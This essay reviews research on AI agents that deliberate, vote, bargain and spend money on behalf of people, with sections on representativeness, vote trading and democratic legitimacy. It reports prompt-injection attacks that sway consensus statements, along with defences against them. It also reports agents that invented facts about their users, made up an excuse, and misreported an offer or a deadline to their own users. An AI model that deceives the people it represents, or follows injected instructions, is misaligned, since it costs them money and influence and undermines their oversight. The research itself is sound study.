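HABERMOLT also evaluated the quality of the winning statements. It compared ten methods of producing a statement, including the deployed one, on each of ten deliberations. Two language models, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, judged the statements on representativeness and actionability. For representativeness, the judge read an agent's memory and opinion, then chose between the method's statement and one that a language model had written from a single prompt. For actionability, the judge scored the statement from 1 (a pure principle) to 5 (text that could appear in a law).

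| Method | Representativeness (GPT / Claude) | Actionability (GPT / Claude) |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed: agents write and rank, Schulze picks | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| Same rankings, another voting rule | 57% / 88% | 2.3 / 1.6 |
| Single prompt | 50% / 50% | 1.8 / 1.4 |
| Single prompt asking for specifics | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |
| One model writes 15 candidates, agents rank | 24% / 36% | 2.3 / 1.8 |

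The deployed method came first on representativeness with both judges. It scored poorly on actionability, although the agents were instructed to write specific statements and rank vague ones low. On this scale, "new housing should come with enough parking" would probably get a 2. To get a 4, a statement would have to specify who must do what, and by when. Low and Duys compare the process to a popularity contest, which produces bland statements that nobody objects to.

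*Habermolt* concludes that a designer has to trade representativeness against actionability, but the results from its two judges, GPT and Claude, support this to different degrees. According to GPT, the prompt that asked for specifics lost badly on representativeness, with 26%. According to Claude, it got 87%, close to the deployed method's 93%, and was also far more actionable. If Claude is right, a council could have a much more useful text that is only slightly less representative.

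A language model judged representativeness by assessing whether a statement suited the person described in another language model's notes. The users themselves were not asked. The deployed method had an advantage on this measure because its winning statement had already come top in a vote among agents reading the same notes. Its candidates had also built up over weeks, while the rival methods started from scratch and finished in one go.

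### Why so few users corrected their agents

Of the 91 users whose agents on the platform had submitted an opinion, only eight had ever revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied, or they may never have looked. Low and Duys suspect that people don't check an agent's work when the outcome changes nothing in their lives, and they found that getting people to return was at least as hard as representing them. The lack of revisions is therefore not evidence that the agents were accurate, and it is a problem for anyone who wants to hold such agents to account.

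The team recorded only 12 exchanges in which a user told an agent what was wrong with an opinion, about half of them after an email prompted the user to check. Users often complained that the agent had put things too strongly. One, for example, changed a description of AI from "essential infrastructure" to "supporting infrastructure". The instruction to avoid hedging may well have caused some of this overstatement. Others wanted a second position included beside the first, and one person wrote, "I don't even know what this is saying."

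Users gave up in three of the 12 exchanges. One of these users had pointed out that central planning failed in the Soviet Union. The agent accepted the point in its rewrite but still argued for world government.

Editing an agent's memory changes what it writes from then on, but not the opinions it has already written in similar deliberations, so the most active agents leave the most to correct. The platform also can't tell whether a user edited the memory because the agent got them wrong or because they changed their mind, and the old opinions need correcting only in the first case.

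To bring people back, HABERMOLT emails them each week about the agent's action that a language model considers most likely to misrepresent them. But the model checks each action against the agent's memory. If a resident's agent has wrongly noted that she opposes tall buildings, the model will not flag an opinion against them. Occasionally emailing her a line from the memory itself, or an opinion picked at random, could help catch the mistake.

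### Agents built from Swiss lawmakers' records

Gudiño-Rosero had his Swiss agents, which modelled 138 members of parliament, draft a common position for each party. A program organised each lawmaker's record into a searchable map for the agent, linking documents, policies, votes and the people a policy affects. The agents then discussed 12 proposals that went to a popular vote between 2024 and 2026.

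For each proposal, every agent wrote a statement of its lawmaker's position, which the instructions fixed to the lawmaker's recorded vote. A mediator, also a language model, wrote four drafts of a party statement. The agents reported what each draft got right, left out or distorted, and gave a one-sentence verdict, which a program turned into a rating from 1 to 5. The best-rated draft and the agents' comments were carried into the next round, and the cycle ran for five rounds.

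To measure how much of a party's range of views a draft captured, Gudiño-Rosero grouped its lawmakers into factions according to how they had voted, and counted a faction as covered if its agents gave the statement an average rating of at least 3.75:

coverage = (number of factions covered) ÷ (number of factions)

If a party has factions of five, four, two and two lawmakers, and a statement satisfies only the two largest, the statement's coverage is 0.5, even though those factions contain nine of the 13 members. Each faction counts equally, so a drafter can't score well by pleasing only the majority.

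The comparison was with the party's own press release on the same proposal, rated by the same agents. After five rounds, the drafts had clearly higher coverage in 47 of 62 cases. The advantage was more common in the centre and on the left:

| Party | Proposals with clearly better coverage |
|---|---|
| The Centre | 9 of 10 |
| FDP.The Liberals | 9 of 10 |
| Social Democrats | 10 of 12 |
| Greens | 9 of 12 |
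| Swiss People's Party | 7 of 11 |
| Evangelical People's Party | 3 of 7 |

The press releases were easy to beat because parties write them to persuade voters and look united, not to list their factions' concerns. The mediator had five rounds of comments from the same agents that supplied the scores, and no lawmakers rated the texts.

Gudiño-Rosero checked the agents by comparing their ratings of press releases with ratings based on the lawmakers' own speeches about those proposals. The correlation was 0.68 for the Social Democrats but only 0.25 for The Centre and 0.22 for the Swiss People's Party. The Centre's near-perfect result therefore depends on agents that represented its lawmakers' views poorly. When ratings based on the speeches replaced the agents' ratings, the drafts still did better in 29 of 42 cases, but in only three of seven for the Liberals.

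Gudiño-Rosero points out that high coverage can also hide disagreement from voters, because a statement that includes a little of what each faction wants may satisfy all of them. He suggests that future versions state the party's recommendation and then list the points on which its members differ.

### Contributions that carry instructions

Gudiño-Rosero measured how far prompt injection can move a common text, using opinions from the Habermas Machine's experiments on 62 policy questions. He replaced one person's opinion in each group with text designed to steer the model, then had seven fairly small models write the group's statement. A classifier judged whether the statement agreed with the proposal, disagreed or was ambiguous. He counted only cases where the model had matched the majority before the attack.

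A single hostile contribution was often enough to change the group's statement. Attacks in favour of a proposal turned 79% of ambiguous statements and 58% of opposing statements into agreement. Evenly split groups, where a single contribution matters most, are thus the easiest to sway. In nearly every model, attacks favouring the positions of right-wing unionist parties worked better than those favouring left-wing pro-independence parties.

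Gudiño-Rosero then added defences to one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, and measured how often its statement still took a different position from the one it should have taken:

| Defence | Statements with the wrong position |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| A second model detects and deletes hostile text | 47.7% |
| Also reduce each opinion to a stance and short reasons | 41.6% |
| Also train the drafting model to count the stances before it writes | 20.2% |

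The detector caught 99% of the hostile texts and deleted no real opinions, yet nearly half the statements were still wrong. Most of the remaining errors must therefore have had another cause, probably that the model is bad at working out what the majority thinks. This would explain why teaching it to count helped the most. A larger model might need less help, but the study didn't test one.

These defences have drawbacks. Even with no attack, the full set of defences changed the position of about 15% of statements. Reducing opinions to a stance and short reasons can also remove conditions, such as the resident's demand that the disabled bays stay. The detector may not stay effective, because the attacks came from a limited set of templates and a determined attacker would adapt.

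Delegates are more exposed to hostile opinions than the Habermas Machine is. On HABERMOLT, every agent that proposes a statement first reads all the opinions, including those from agents run by other people, so one hostile opinion can reach many drafters. In the Habermas Machine, the human participants rank the statements themselves and would probably notice one that had nothing to do with their discussion. If agents also do the ranking, it might be that no person reads the winning statement before the platform publishes it.

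### Dividing the work between delegates and people

The evidence on who should write the candidate statements is mixed. On HABERMOLT, statements from the agents themselves scored better than those from a central model. In the Swiss experiment, a version without a mediator, in which every agent wrote its own draft, did worse in all three parties where Gudiño-Rosero tried it. Language models did the judging in both cases. A council can put both kinds of draft into the same vote, because the Schulze method tolerates near-copies. It could also have a model make the winning statement more specific, as *Habermolt* suggests, but the delegates would then need to rank the new version against the old one.

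People should do the final ranking where they can. In the Habermas Machine, predicted rankings were used to cut many drafts down to a few, and the participants decided between those. The same division of work would suit a town. The delegates of 1,000 residents could write a hundred drafts and reduce them to three, which each resident could read and rank in a few minutes. If that is too much to ask of everyone, a random sample of residents could do it, and the council could compare the sample's rankings with those their delegates submitted.

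Whether to produce one text depends on how divided the residents are. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself, and that Habermas never said discussion should aim at consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that people can endorse a group statement as a fair account of a disagreement without sharing every view in it. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) gives a useful form for such a text, in which the group agrees on one thing but disagrees on another. For the car park, the statement might be that residents agree the disabled bays must stay but are split over the flats. If they don't agree on even that much, several statements would represent their views more accurately than one.

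A delegate should consult the person it represents when its memory has nothing specific about the topic. HABERMOLT's agents are supposed to stay out of such deliberations, but the identical openings suggest that they often join anyway. A simple rule would be easier to enforce, such as requiring the agent to quote the line in its memory that supports each opinion, and to interview the person if there isn't one.

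The principal should also see any text that will carry her name or commit her to something new. If a resident's delegate ranked "enough parking" first and a later draft specifies forty spaces on the site of the playground, she has not agreed to that plan. The council can no longer rely on the earlier ranking to know what she thinks, so someone has to ask her.

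## Having delegates bargain, trade votes and spend money

Suppose the resident supports both the flats and the night bus, and her delegate has predicted both answers correctly. Another agent offers to vote for the bus if her delegate votes against the flats. If she values the bus at 60 points and the flats at 10, the trade is worth

60 × (rise in the bus's chance of passing) − 10 × (fall in the flats' chance of passing)

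If each vote shifts a proposal's chance of passing by five percentage points, she gains 3 points and loses 0.5. If the bus is certain to pass anyway, she gains nothing and still loses 0.5. A delegate that bargains therefore has to know how strongly its principal feels, whose votes could change the result, and what her limits are. She may refuse to give up the disabled bays whatever she is offered, or object to trading votes at all.

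The delegate also has to stay on its principal's side while it talks to someone else. Language models learn to help whoever they are talking to, and *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) argues that this habit is exactly wrong for an agent that has to defend that person's interests against the other party.

### The Stanford legislature

A week after the Stanford students taught their agents how they would vote, the class put the agents in a simulated legislature, described in *Training AI to Govern for Us*. The agents voted on the three shareholder proposals that had divided the students most. Each agent had 100 tokens and could make public statements and offer other agents tokens for votes. Once an agent accepted a deal, the program fixed its vote so the agent couldn't change it later. On every turn, each agent saw the full history, the current tally, the offers it had received, the other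 agents' active deals and its own balance. Students could read their agent's reasoning on a screen, but they couldn't redirect the agent or veto its deals.

One agent sold its vote on the proposal its student cared about least, then spent the tokens on the other two. Nobody had told it to, and the student said it was what he would have wanted a strategic legislator to do. The lecturer acknowledges that it may have been a fluke.

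Another agent voted against its student's preferences on all three proposals, failed to persuade anyone to make a deal, and gave no clear reason. The pressure of bargaining may have caused this, but ordinary inaccuracy could also explain it. In the earlier test, the agents matched their students' votes 62% of the time. If each vote had an independent 38% chance of being wrong, an agent would get all three wrong about 5% of the time (0.38³), so one or two of the thirty agents should have done so even without bargaining.

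A third student's agent gave up the issue she cared about most. In the fourth and most widespread pattern, agents kept paying other agents that were already voting the way they wanted.

Paying agents that already support a proposal is usually a mistake. Suppose 12 of 30 agents favour a proposal that needs 16 votes, and an agent that wants it to pass has 96 tokens to spend. If it pays eight tokens to each of the 12 supporters, the proposal still has 12 votes and fails. The proposal would pass if the agent could instead convert four opponents for 24 tokens each. Opponents who hardly mind losing take the fewest tokens to convert, so the agent also needs some idea of how strongly the others feel.

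Paying a supporter can make sense because deals were binding, so the payment could stop the other side from buying that vote later. But this protection helps only if the proposal has a majority or is about to get one. Keeping 12 votes out of 30 still leaves it short. The agents could see the tally, but several students noticed that the payments didn't seem to be based on any calculation of which votes mattered.

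This was a single run with a small model, and the tokens were worth nothing outside the game. Students lost nothing if their agents wasted them, so the run provides little evidence of how agents would handle money. The lecturer doesn't know how far the results depended on details such as the number of tokens or the binding deals, and suggests twenty more runs that vary them.

An earlier experiment of his went wrong in a different way. Agents with conflicting goals had to divide a fixed pool of tokens, and he encouraged them to write their own constitution. Over twelve sessions, the constitution grew from under 200 words to almost 10,000, and by the end the agents were spending nearly all their debating time on procedure.

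### A village fund

In June 2026, agents allocated real money at Edge Esmeralda, a month-long temporary community in Northern California. Cosmos Institute ran the experiment with the community's organisers and describes it in *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened*. Participants had 239 personal agents, which could recommend events, look up information and contact other people's agents.

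The Simocracy project let residents create "Sims", AI personas with their own values and speaking styles, to decide how to spend a community fund. Residents created 82 Sims, so most of the people with a personal agent probably had no Sim. There were 35 proposals, including filament for 3D printers, a sauna, a study of trauma imaging and a bucket hat made from recycled fishing nets. The fund paid out $10,000 in ten rounds of $1,000.

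In each round, every participating Sim assessed the proposals independently. It explained its reasoning in writing and drew a curve for each proposal, showing how much value it expected more money to add at each level of funding. A program called the S-Process then combined the curves into an allocation.

A simple way to combine such curves is to average them and give each successive sum to whichever proposal would benefit most. Suppose the Sims' average values for two proposals are as follows:

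| Proposal | First $250 | Second $250 | Third $250 | Fourth $250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printer filament | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Sauna | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The first $250 goes to the filament, where it adds 7, because it would add only 4 to the sauna. Another $250 of filament would add only 2, so the remaining $750 goes to the sauna in three sums of $250, which add 4, 4 and 3. A vote between the two would have shown which was more popular, but not that extra filament is much less useful after the first $250.

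Curves like these record how much a person cares, which a yes-or-no answer doesn't, and the Sims could use that information without bargaining. But the method gives agents a reason to exaggerate. If one Sim multiplied all its values by ten, the average would move towards its favourites, unless the program first put everyone's values on the same scale. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-maker, uses a process of the same name with human recommenders. The Sims worked alone, but these recommenders adjust their curves through discussion, according to *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open*, so they have a chance to challenge an inflated one.

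The residents did not confirm the allocation before it went on the public record. One said that their Sim "did vote pretty much how I would have", and another liked theirs but corrected one of its votes. Two comments are too few to tell whether the Sims represented 82 people accurately. It would have been a better test to ask residents to draw a few curves of their own before they saw their Sim's. Cosmos Institute accepts that more consequential decisions would need the principals' approval, along with rules on matters such as correction and appeal.

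### Introductions that people could refuse

The village's agents negotiated mostly over introductions. Before the event, Edge Esmeralda (2026) predicted that agents would also trade time slots, access to venues and support in village decisions, and that some would adopt strategies their people would not endorse.

Participants asked their agents for 505 things, from a co-founder to a buyer for a spare bottle of milk. A service called Index Network found 9,688 possible connections. The agents questioned each other about these, and a match went ahead only if both found a reason to continue. Most negotiations (82%) ended within two exchanges. About twenty participants wrote their own rules for how their agent should negotiate, although nobody had suggested it.

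The system proposed 572 of these matches to the people concerned, who accepted 147 (26%), meaning that they started chatting. In the other cases, at least one person did not take up the introduction. Some of them were probably busy, since residents complained of having too many promising people to meet. Even so, 26% is a low rate of approval for agents that might one day make binding deals. Bad matches did little harm here because people could ignore them, but people could not stop an allocation from the fund.

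Some agents also invented facts about the people they served. One early tester wrote that their agent had "hallucinated an interesting summary about me", and other agents credited people with ideas those people had never had. Such an error could harm the person in a negotiation. If the resident's delegate acts on the false claim that she is about to buy a car, it may trade away the night bus.

### Claude agents in a marketplace

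The best evidence on agents that bargain for real people comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). It reports an experiment in which 69 of the company's employees each had $100 to spend in a market for second-hand goods. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. The agents then posted items, made offers and closed deals on Slack without consulting anyone.

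Anthropic ran the market four times with the same people and goods. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Only one of the all-Opus runs counted. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met and exchanged the goods.

Participants were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. The agents still made odd mistakes. One bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. Another, while arranging for someone to spend a day with a colleague's dog, apologised for a late reply and made up a house move as the excuse.

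In the mixed runs, people with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku, the weaker agent. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the average price was about $20. In the clearest example, the same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was. In the run that counted, the average person sold 2.7 items and bought 2.7. At those rates, having Haiku instead of Opus would have cost them about $14 of their $100, not counting the lost deals.

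Instructions seemed to matter much less than the model. Some people told their agents to bargain hard and others told them to be friendly, but aggressive agents did not get significantly better prices once Anthropic controlled for the higher prices their owners had asked for.

Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage. Participants rated the fairness of deals on a scale where 4 was even-handed, and the averages were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. But the evidence that people did not notice is weaker than the evidence for the price gap. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. That split could easily be chance, but the group is too small to rule out a real preference for Opus.

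These people were also unusually well placed to notice, because the survey showed them the results of all four runs. Someone who uses a single agent sees only the deal it made. The resident would have even less information, since she has no market price by which to judge what a vote on the flats should have earned.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, found similar gaps when agents haggled over electronics, vehicles and property. They matched a strong agent, DeepSeek-R1, against three weaker models. Compared with deals between two strong agents, weak sellers earned 9.5% less on average and weak buyers paid up to 2% more. One of the weak models, Qwen2.5-7B, exceeded its buyer's budget about 12% of the time. Some buyer agents told the seller their budget and then paid more than the list price. All the models are now old, and nobody owned the goods or the money,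 so the study can't show whether people would notice such losses.

### Why unequal models mean unequal representation

A person with a weaker agent loses money in a market and influence in a chamber where delegates trade votes, even though everyone in the chamber formally has one vote.

Suppose a vote normally costs 20 tokens and the gaps from Project Deal carry over in proportion. A strong agent would then sell a vote for about 22.7 tokens and buy one for about 17.6. If it sold four votes on subjects its principal doesn't care about, it could buy five on subjects she does. A weaker agent that bought and sold at 20 could buy only four. With forty proposals a year, the difference could add up to several votes on the issues that matter most to her. Nobody has measured whether bargaining over votes produces gaps this large, but if it does, people who can pay for a better model would in effect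 have more votes.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions two remedies that others have proposed: guaranteeing everyone a basic service, and letting agents deal only with others of similar ability. The second makes sense for shopping but not for a council, where it would put richer and poorer residents' delegates in separate chambers. The natural remedy for a town is to give every resident the same model.

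Issuing one model to everyone would remove the kind of gap that Anthropic found, so it seems worth doing. But it would address only the quality of people's agents, which *Agentic Inequality* (2025) distinguishes from whether people have an agent they can use and how many they have. The town would also have to limit each resident to one delegate and help people who struggle to set theirs up.

Even if everyone had the same model, some people would get more out of it than others. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2026) asked people to write instructions for agents that would buy and sell a used car. The seller could get $18,000 elsewhere and the buyer could pay $22,000 elsewhere, so each pair of agents had $4,000 to divide. All participants had the same goal and could test their instructions as often as they liked. The results varied at least as much as when people negotiated for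 themselves. Personal characteristics such as gender and personality, which the agents never saw, explained about 17% of the variation. Using a better model made little difference.

That seems to contradict Project Deal, where results depended on the model and hardly at all on the instructions. The difference may be because Anthropic built the agents' prompts from participants' answers to an interviewer's questions, so nobody was at a disadvantage for being bad at writing prompts. If that is right, a town should give everyone the same interview as well as the same model.

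How much time people can spend advising their agent may also matter. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 negotiations in which both sides used the same model. When one side's agent could consult its user, that side earned 13.7% more on average than in the same games without a user. The gain was 7% when the user gave advice only at the start, and it disappeared when the user only said things like "I'll leave it to you". A language model played the user, so the study doesn't show how much real people's advice would help.

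The gain also came mainly from haggling over a single sum. It was 36% in one price negotiation but close to zero in both games where the agents divided several kinds of goods. Trading votes on different subjects is more like dividing goods, so a resident too busy to advise her delegate might lose less than the average gain.

Running every agent in the chamber on the same model could also change how they deal with each other. In *NomicLaw*, a law-making simulation from 2025, agents changed their vote between consecutive rounds 43% of the time when they all ran on the same model and 72% of the time when the models were mixed. Same-model agents also switched coalitions less. If a town's delegates behaved the same way, a minority might find it harder to build a new majority.

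### An advantage for people the model already understands

Another drawback of a shared model appears in the mathematics of *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*. When a delegate lacks information about its principal, it falls back on the model's default guess about people in general, so someone close to that default gets good representation without any effort.

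In the paper's model, two people have to agree on a number, such as how many storeys to build on the car park. Each decides how much to tell their delegate, which then takes the position

λ × (what the person wants) + (1 − λ) × (the model's default)

Here λ runs from 0, if the person reveals nothing, to 1, if they reveal everything. The decision is the average of the two delegates' positions. Each person wants to keep their own loss low:

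loss = (what the person wants − the decision)² + cost of revealing λ

The cost rises ever faster as λ approaches 1. The paper's simulations use the formula −ln(1 − λ), and the examples below use the same formula with a default of three storeys.

Suppose the resident wants six storeys and her neighbour wants four. In person, they would settle on five. With delegates, the resident's best choice is to reveal about 81% of her preference, so her delegate asks for 5.4 storeys. The neighbour's best choice is to reveal nothing, so his delegate asks for the default of three. The decision is about 4.2 storeys, which is closer than five to what he wants and further from what she wants, although both used the same model.

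If both want six storeys, each relies partly on the other to make the case and reveals only two thirds. Both delegates then ask for five, so the decision is five rather than six. If the resident wants six and the neighbour wants no building at all, each reveals eight ninths to counter the other. The decision is then three storeys, the same as if they had met. The paper proves more generally that people with opposing preferences reveal more than people who agree, when their distances from the default are the same.

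The paper's model assigns complete disclosure an infinite penalty, so nobody reveals everything. It also assumes that each person knows what the other wants, and that the delegates' positions are averaged, so they never bargain. The paper includes no experiment with people. The result about the default is still plausible, because it needs only a delegate that fills gaps with the same guess for everyone. A town could reduce the advantage by giving more interview time to residents whose views differ most from the language model's guesses.

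### Asking before a deal becomes binding

The simplest protection against a bad trade is to let the principal refuse it, as the villagers could refuse introductions. Most people seem to want this control, but it may make them miss some good deals.

In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each chip was worth different amounts to different people. Participants could get help from an AI adviser that recommended moves, a coach that commented on their plans, or a delegate that acted without their approval. The same model powered all three. Groups with access to the delegate achieved about 62% of the greatest possible gain, compared with 54% for groups in an earlier study that had no AI. The difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The adviser brought almost no improvement,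 yet 44% of participants said they would choose it in future, compared with only 19% for the delegate.

The adviser may have failed because people changed its recommendations, sending its offers unaltered only 71% of the time. People tended to prefer cautious, even swaps, while the delegate proposed large, uneven ones that left both sides better off. But the value of every chip was fixed in advance, so the delegate did not have to guess what its principal wanted. When the resident's delegate proposes a surprising trade, it may have found a good deal or misunderstood her, and she is the best person to tell which.

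The resident's approval protects her only if she knows what she is approving. Pan and colleagues found that an agent misled or unduly pressured its own user in 14.3% of the games in which a user was present. One agent reported an offer of $52 when the real offer was $48. Another said it would close the deal unless the user objected within two minutes, although there was no time limit. The council's software, rather than the delegate, should therefore show the resident the terms, taken directly from the recorded offer: her vote against the flats in exchange for one vote for the night bus.

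## Whether a parliament of simulated delegates has the authority of a real one

Suppose the town gives every resident a delegate, and the delegates approve the flats by 520 votes to 480. A resident on the losing side asks why he should accept the result. The council might tell him that the flats are a good decision, that he had the same say as everyone else, or that most residents are happy with this way of deciding. Each claim needs different evidence, because any of them can be true while the others are false.

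A planner who consulted nobody might make a good decision, but the people who lost out would have had no say in it. A fair referendum can also approve a terrible plan. People may be content with a procedure that has cheated them if they don't find out. A survey can therefore show whether residents accept a chamber of simulated delegates, but not whether the chamber gives them a real and equal share in the decision as citizens.

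### Who answers for a delegate's vote

Pitkin examined two formal accounts of what makes someone a representative. The first requires the people represented to authorise the representative beforehand, and the second requires the representative to answer to them afterwards. She thought both were incomplete, because neither describes what a representative should do in between.

A simulated delegate is better authorised by the person it represents than most politicians are. A resident appoints her own delegate, whereas her councillor may have won with other people's votes. She can also dismiss the delegate at any time, without waiting for an election or persuading anyone else to agree.

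Accountability is harder. Dismissing the delegate doesn't undo its vote for the flats. Residents can demand reasons from a councillor in public, and the councillor may lose a job they want to keep, but software has nothing to lose. Interaksyon's *Could AI replace politicians?* points out that people expect politicians to take responsibility for their choices. If a delegate misreads its interview, the resident may blame the council, the council may blame the company that supplied the delegate, and the company may blame the resident's instructions. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) describes the same problem with simulated populations, where the technology seems to have made the decision and everyone involved can blame someone else.

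A defender of delegates can reply that voters don't answer to anyone either. The resident could vote against the flats out of spite, and the secret ballot would protect her. If her delegate merely casts her vote, it resembles a postal ballot more than a councillor, and it only has to be reliable. This seems right for a single vote, but not when many delegates share a fault. A ballot lost in the post affects one voter, but a software update that turns 50 votes the same way changes the town's result, and somebody has to answer for it. Luo and colleagues would require an official record of who made each important choice. The town's record would include who picked the model, who tested it and what it is known to get wrong.

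The resident also has a right to correct her delegate, but people may rarely use such a right. Only eight of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion on HABERMOLT ever revised one. An unused right can still have value. Few people appeal against parking fines, but the possibility of an appeal probably makes wardens more careful. The possibility that a principal will check does not make a delegate more careful, although it might make the company behind the delegate more careful.

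Correction also depends on noticing the mistake. Suppose the delegate casts 40 votes a year and gets six of them wrong, and the resident checks four at random. The chance that all four are correct is

(34/40) × (33/39) × (32/38) × (31/37) ≈ 0.51

So a resident who checks a tenth of her delegate's votes still has about a 50% chance of finding nothing wrong. She may also check too few, since Fell warns that people who help design an agent may trust it too much. A right to correct is much more useful if the council tells her about each vote in time to change it than if she has to go looking.

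Her right to dismiss the delegate could also weaken over time. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, call this problem dependency. A government that hands work to AI may lose the staff and skills it would need to take the work back. After ten years of delegates, residents could still dismiss them, but the town might have no polling staff and many residents might never have read a planning proposal.

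### Six democratic values

Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, make a detailed philosophical case against letting language models vote for people. They judge proposals by six values that democratic institutions serve:

| Value | What it means |
|---|---|
| Equality | Everyone has an equal right to contribute to the control of political power |
| Authorisation | Those who use power do so with people's permission and answer to them |
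| Participation | Taking part in politics is a good in itself and develops civic virtue |
| Conciliation | People with opposing interests find compromises, and losers have a clear reason to accept defeat |
| Transformation | People change their views by engaging with those who disagree |
| Collective intelligence | Many people together know more and decide better |

Lazar and Manuali begin by setting aside the objection that current models predict people badly, and imagine delegates that work well. Such delegates might represent voters more faithfully than politicians, who often do so poorly. If the delegates' judgements could be combined fairly, a country could gain some of the benefits of direct participation without requiring more of its citizens than it does now. Lazar and Manuali think the experiment is worth running.

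They then argue that good predictions would not be enough. On conciliation, they object that a losing minority needs a reason to accept the outcome. The losers can see that they lost a show of hands, but when a language model produces the outcome, they cannot inspect how it did so, reproduce the result, or be sure that nobody interfered.

This objection is strong against a model that writes a consensus statement and declares it the winner. It is weaker against a chamber of delegates, which can decide by simple majority and publish the count. A resident on the losing side can check that his own delegate voted as he would have. But he can't check the other 999, and if the ballot is secret, he can't ask the 520 residents whose delegates voted in favor whether they agree. The random checks suggested earlier, in which residents vote on some proposals themselves, would give him some assurance if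 the council published the results.

A transparent count does not answer the other objections, which concern participation, transformation and collective intelligence. Lazar and Manuali conclude that language models should be kept "well clear of formal democratic decision-making processes". A procedure for settling conflicts has to be fair, simple, secure, transparent and open to challenge, and they doubt that language models will ever meet that standard.

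Lazar and Manuali are more hopeful about the informal public sphere, the everyday discussion in which people get information, form opinions and hold governments to account. Language models could moderate online discussions, rank posts to discourage extremism, translate official documents, or help people find obscure advice on government websites. The two would also welcome AI-supported forums where people learn what their fellow citizens think, as long as the forums don't decide anything.

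They admit there is no sharp line between formal and informal. A poll of delegates that binds nobody would be on the informal side. But if the council followed the poll every time, the delegates would in effect be making the decision, without any of the safeguards of a formal vote.

### Changing minds when the person is absent

People who deliberate are supposed to listen to each other and sometimes change their minds. Simulated delegates can appear to do much the same. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) gave language models the identities of invented Korean citizens and had them debate policy questions in groups of six, three on each side. Over three rounds, 35% to 50% of the agents changed position. Two other language models rated the discussions as respectful and the agents as more responsive to each other with each round.

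Jang and colleagues then reran the debates, but let each agent see only its own earlier contributions. In five of the six models they tested, the groups reached nearly the same final positions as in the original debates, so most of the apparent persuasion did not come from other agents' arguments. When the researchers added a one-line reminder of each agent's starting position, the agents changed position far less.

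A designer can remind a delegate of its principal's view, but the delegate then hardly changes its position, so it may ignore a good argument that would have persuaded the principal. Without the reminder, the delegate changes its position a lot, but mostly for reasons unrelated to what the other delegates said.

The team also built agents from the survey records of 498 people questioned for a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll about two nuclear reactors. The agents did not match the real panel's initial opinions or how those opinions changed. A survey record contains less information than a long interview, so delegates with more information might do better. But nobody has shown that a delegate can predict how a discussion would change its principal's mind.

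Even a perfect prediction would leave the resident's mind unchanged. Lazar and Manuali distinguish two problems. The first is that delegates treat preferences as fixed, which a designer could partly solve by interviewing people again. The second is that the resident never meets the neighbour who disagrees with her. Lazar and Manuali think that seeing the question from his side, and adjusting her view because of it, has a value that better prediction could not replace.

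A delegate could at least report back to the resident, for example by saying, "Most people who opposed the flats were worried about disabled parking. Does that change your view?" Some evidence suggests that people's views still change when an agent speaks for them. When people in the experiment by Anthis and colleagues joined the discussion themselves, their preferred budgets changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points, only 1.5 points more than when an agent spoke for them. But the other speakers were AI agents in both cases, so the comparison does not show what people lose by not meeting each other. The interview may also have caused some of the change among people represented by agents.

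### What people learn by taking part

Politics also shapes the people who take part in it. Someone who helps decide about the flats has to read the proposal, listen to objections and share responsibility for the result. Cosmos Institute worries that agents could give people more representation while they read less, hear fewer opposing arguments and take less responsibility. Lazar and Manuali argue that nobody can develop civic virtue by handing politics to an AI agent.

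The best reply is that most people already take little part. The resident was never going to read 40 planning proposals a year. *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) proposes a political delegate for every citizen and lets people decide how much freedom to give their delegate and when to step in. The resident could leave 35 routine proposals to hers and use the time to study the five she cares about, but she could just as easily stop reading any of them.

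It is unclear which of these would happen, but a town could find out by recruiting volunteers, giving half of them a delegate by lottery, and comparing how many proposals each group read over a year. It could also ask both groups to explain the best argument against their own view.

Lack of time keeps some people out of community decisions, and so does the belief that their view would change nothing. In a Collective Intelligence Project survey of 1,103 people in 69 countries, 48.7% called this a main obstacle to having a say. A delegate doesn't remove that obstacle if the council ignores the delegates too. In the same survey, 77.2% said they would be more likely to take part if an AI sent them a report on how a decision would affect their household. People often do less than they say they will, but such a report costs little and leaves the judgement to them, so it seems worth trying before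 a delegate.

### When everyone's delegate makes the same mistake

The Condorcet jury theorem is the classic mathematical argument for trusting a majority on questions that have a right answer, such as whether the flats would increase flooding. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and their errors are independent, the probability that the majority is right approaches certainty as the group grows.

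With 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right if at least 51 of them are:

P = Σ (from k = 51 to 101) C(101, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.98

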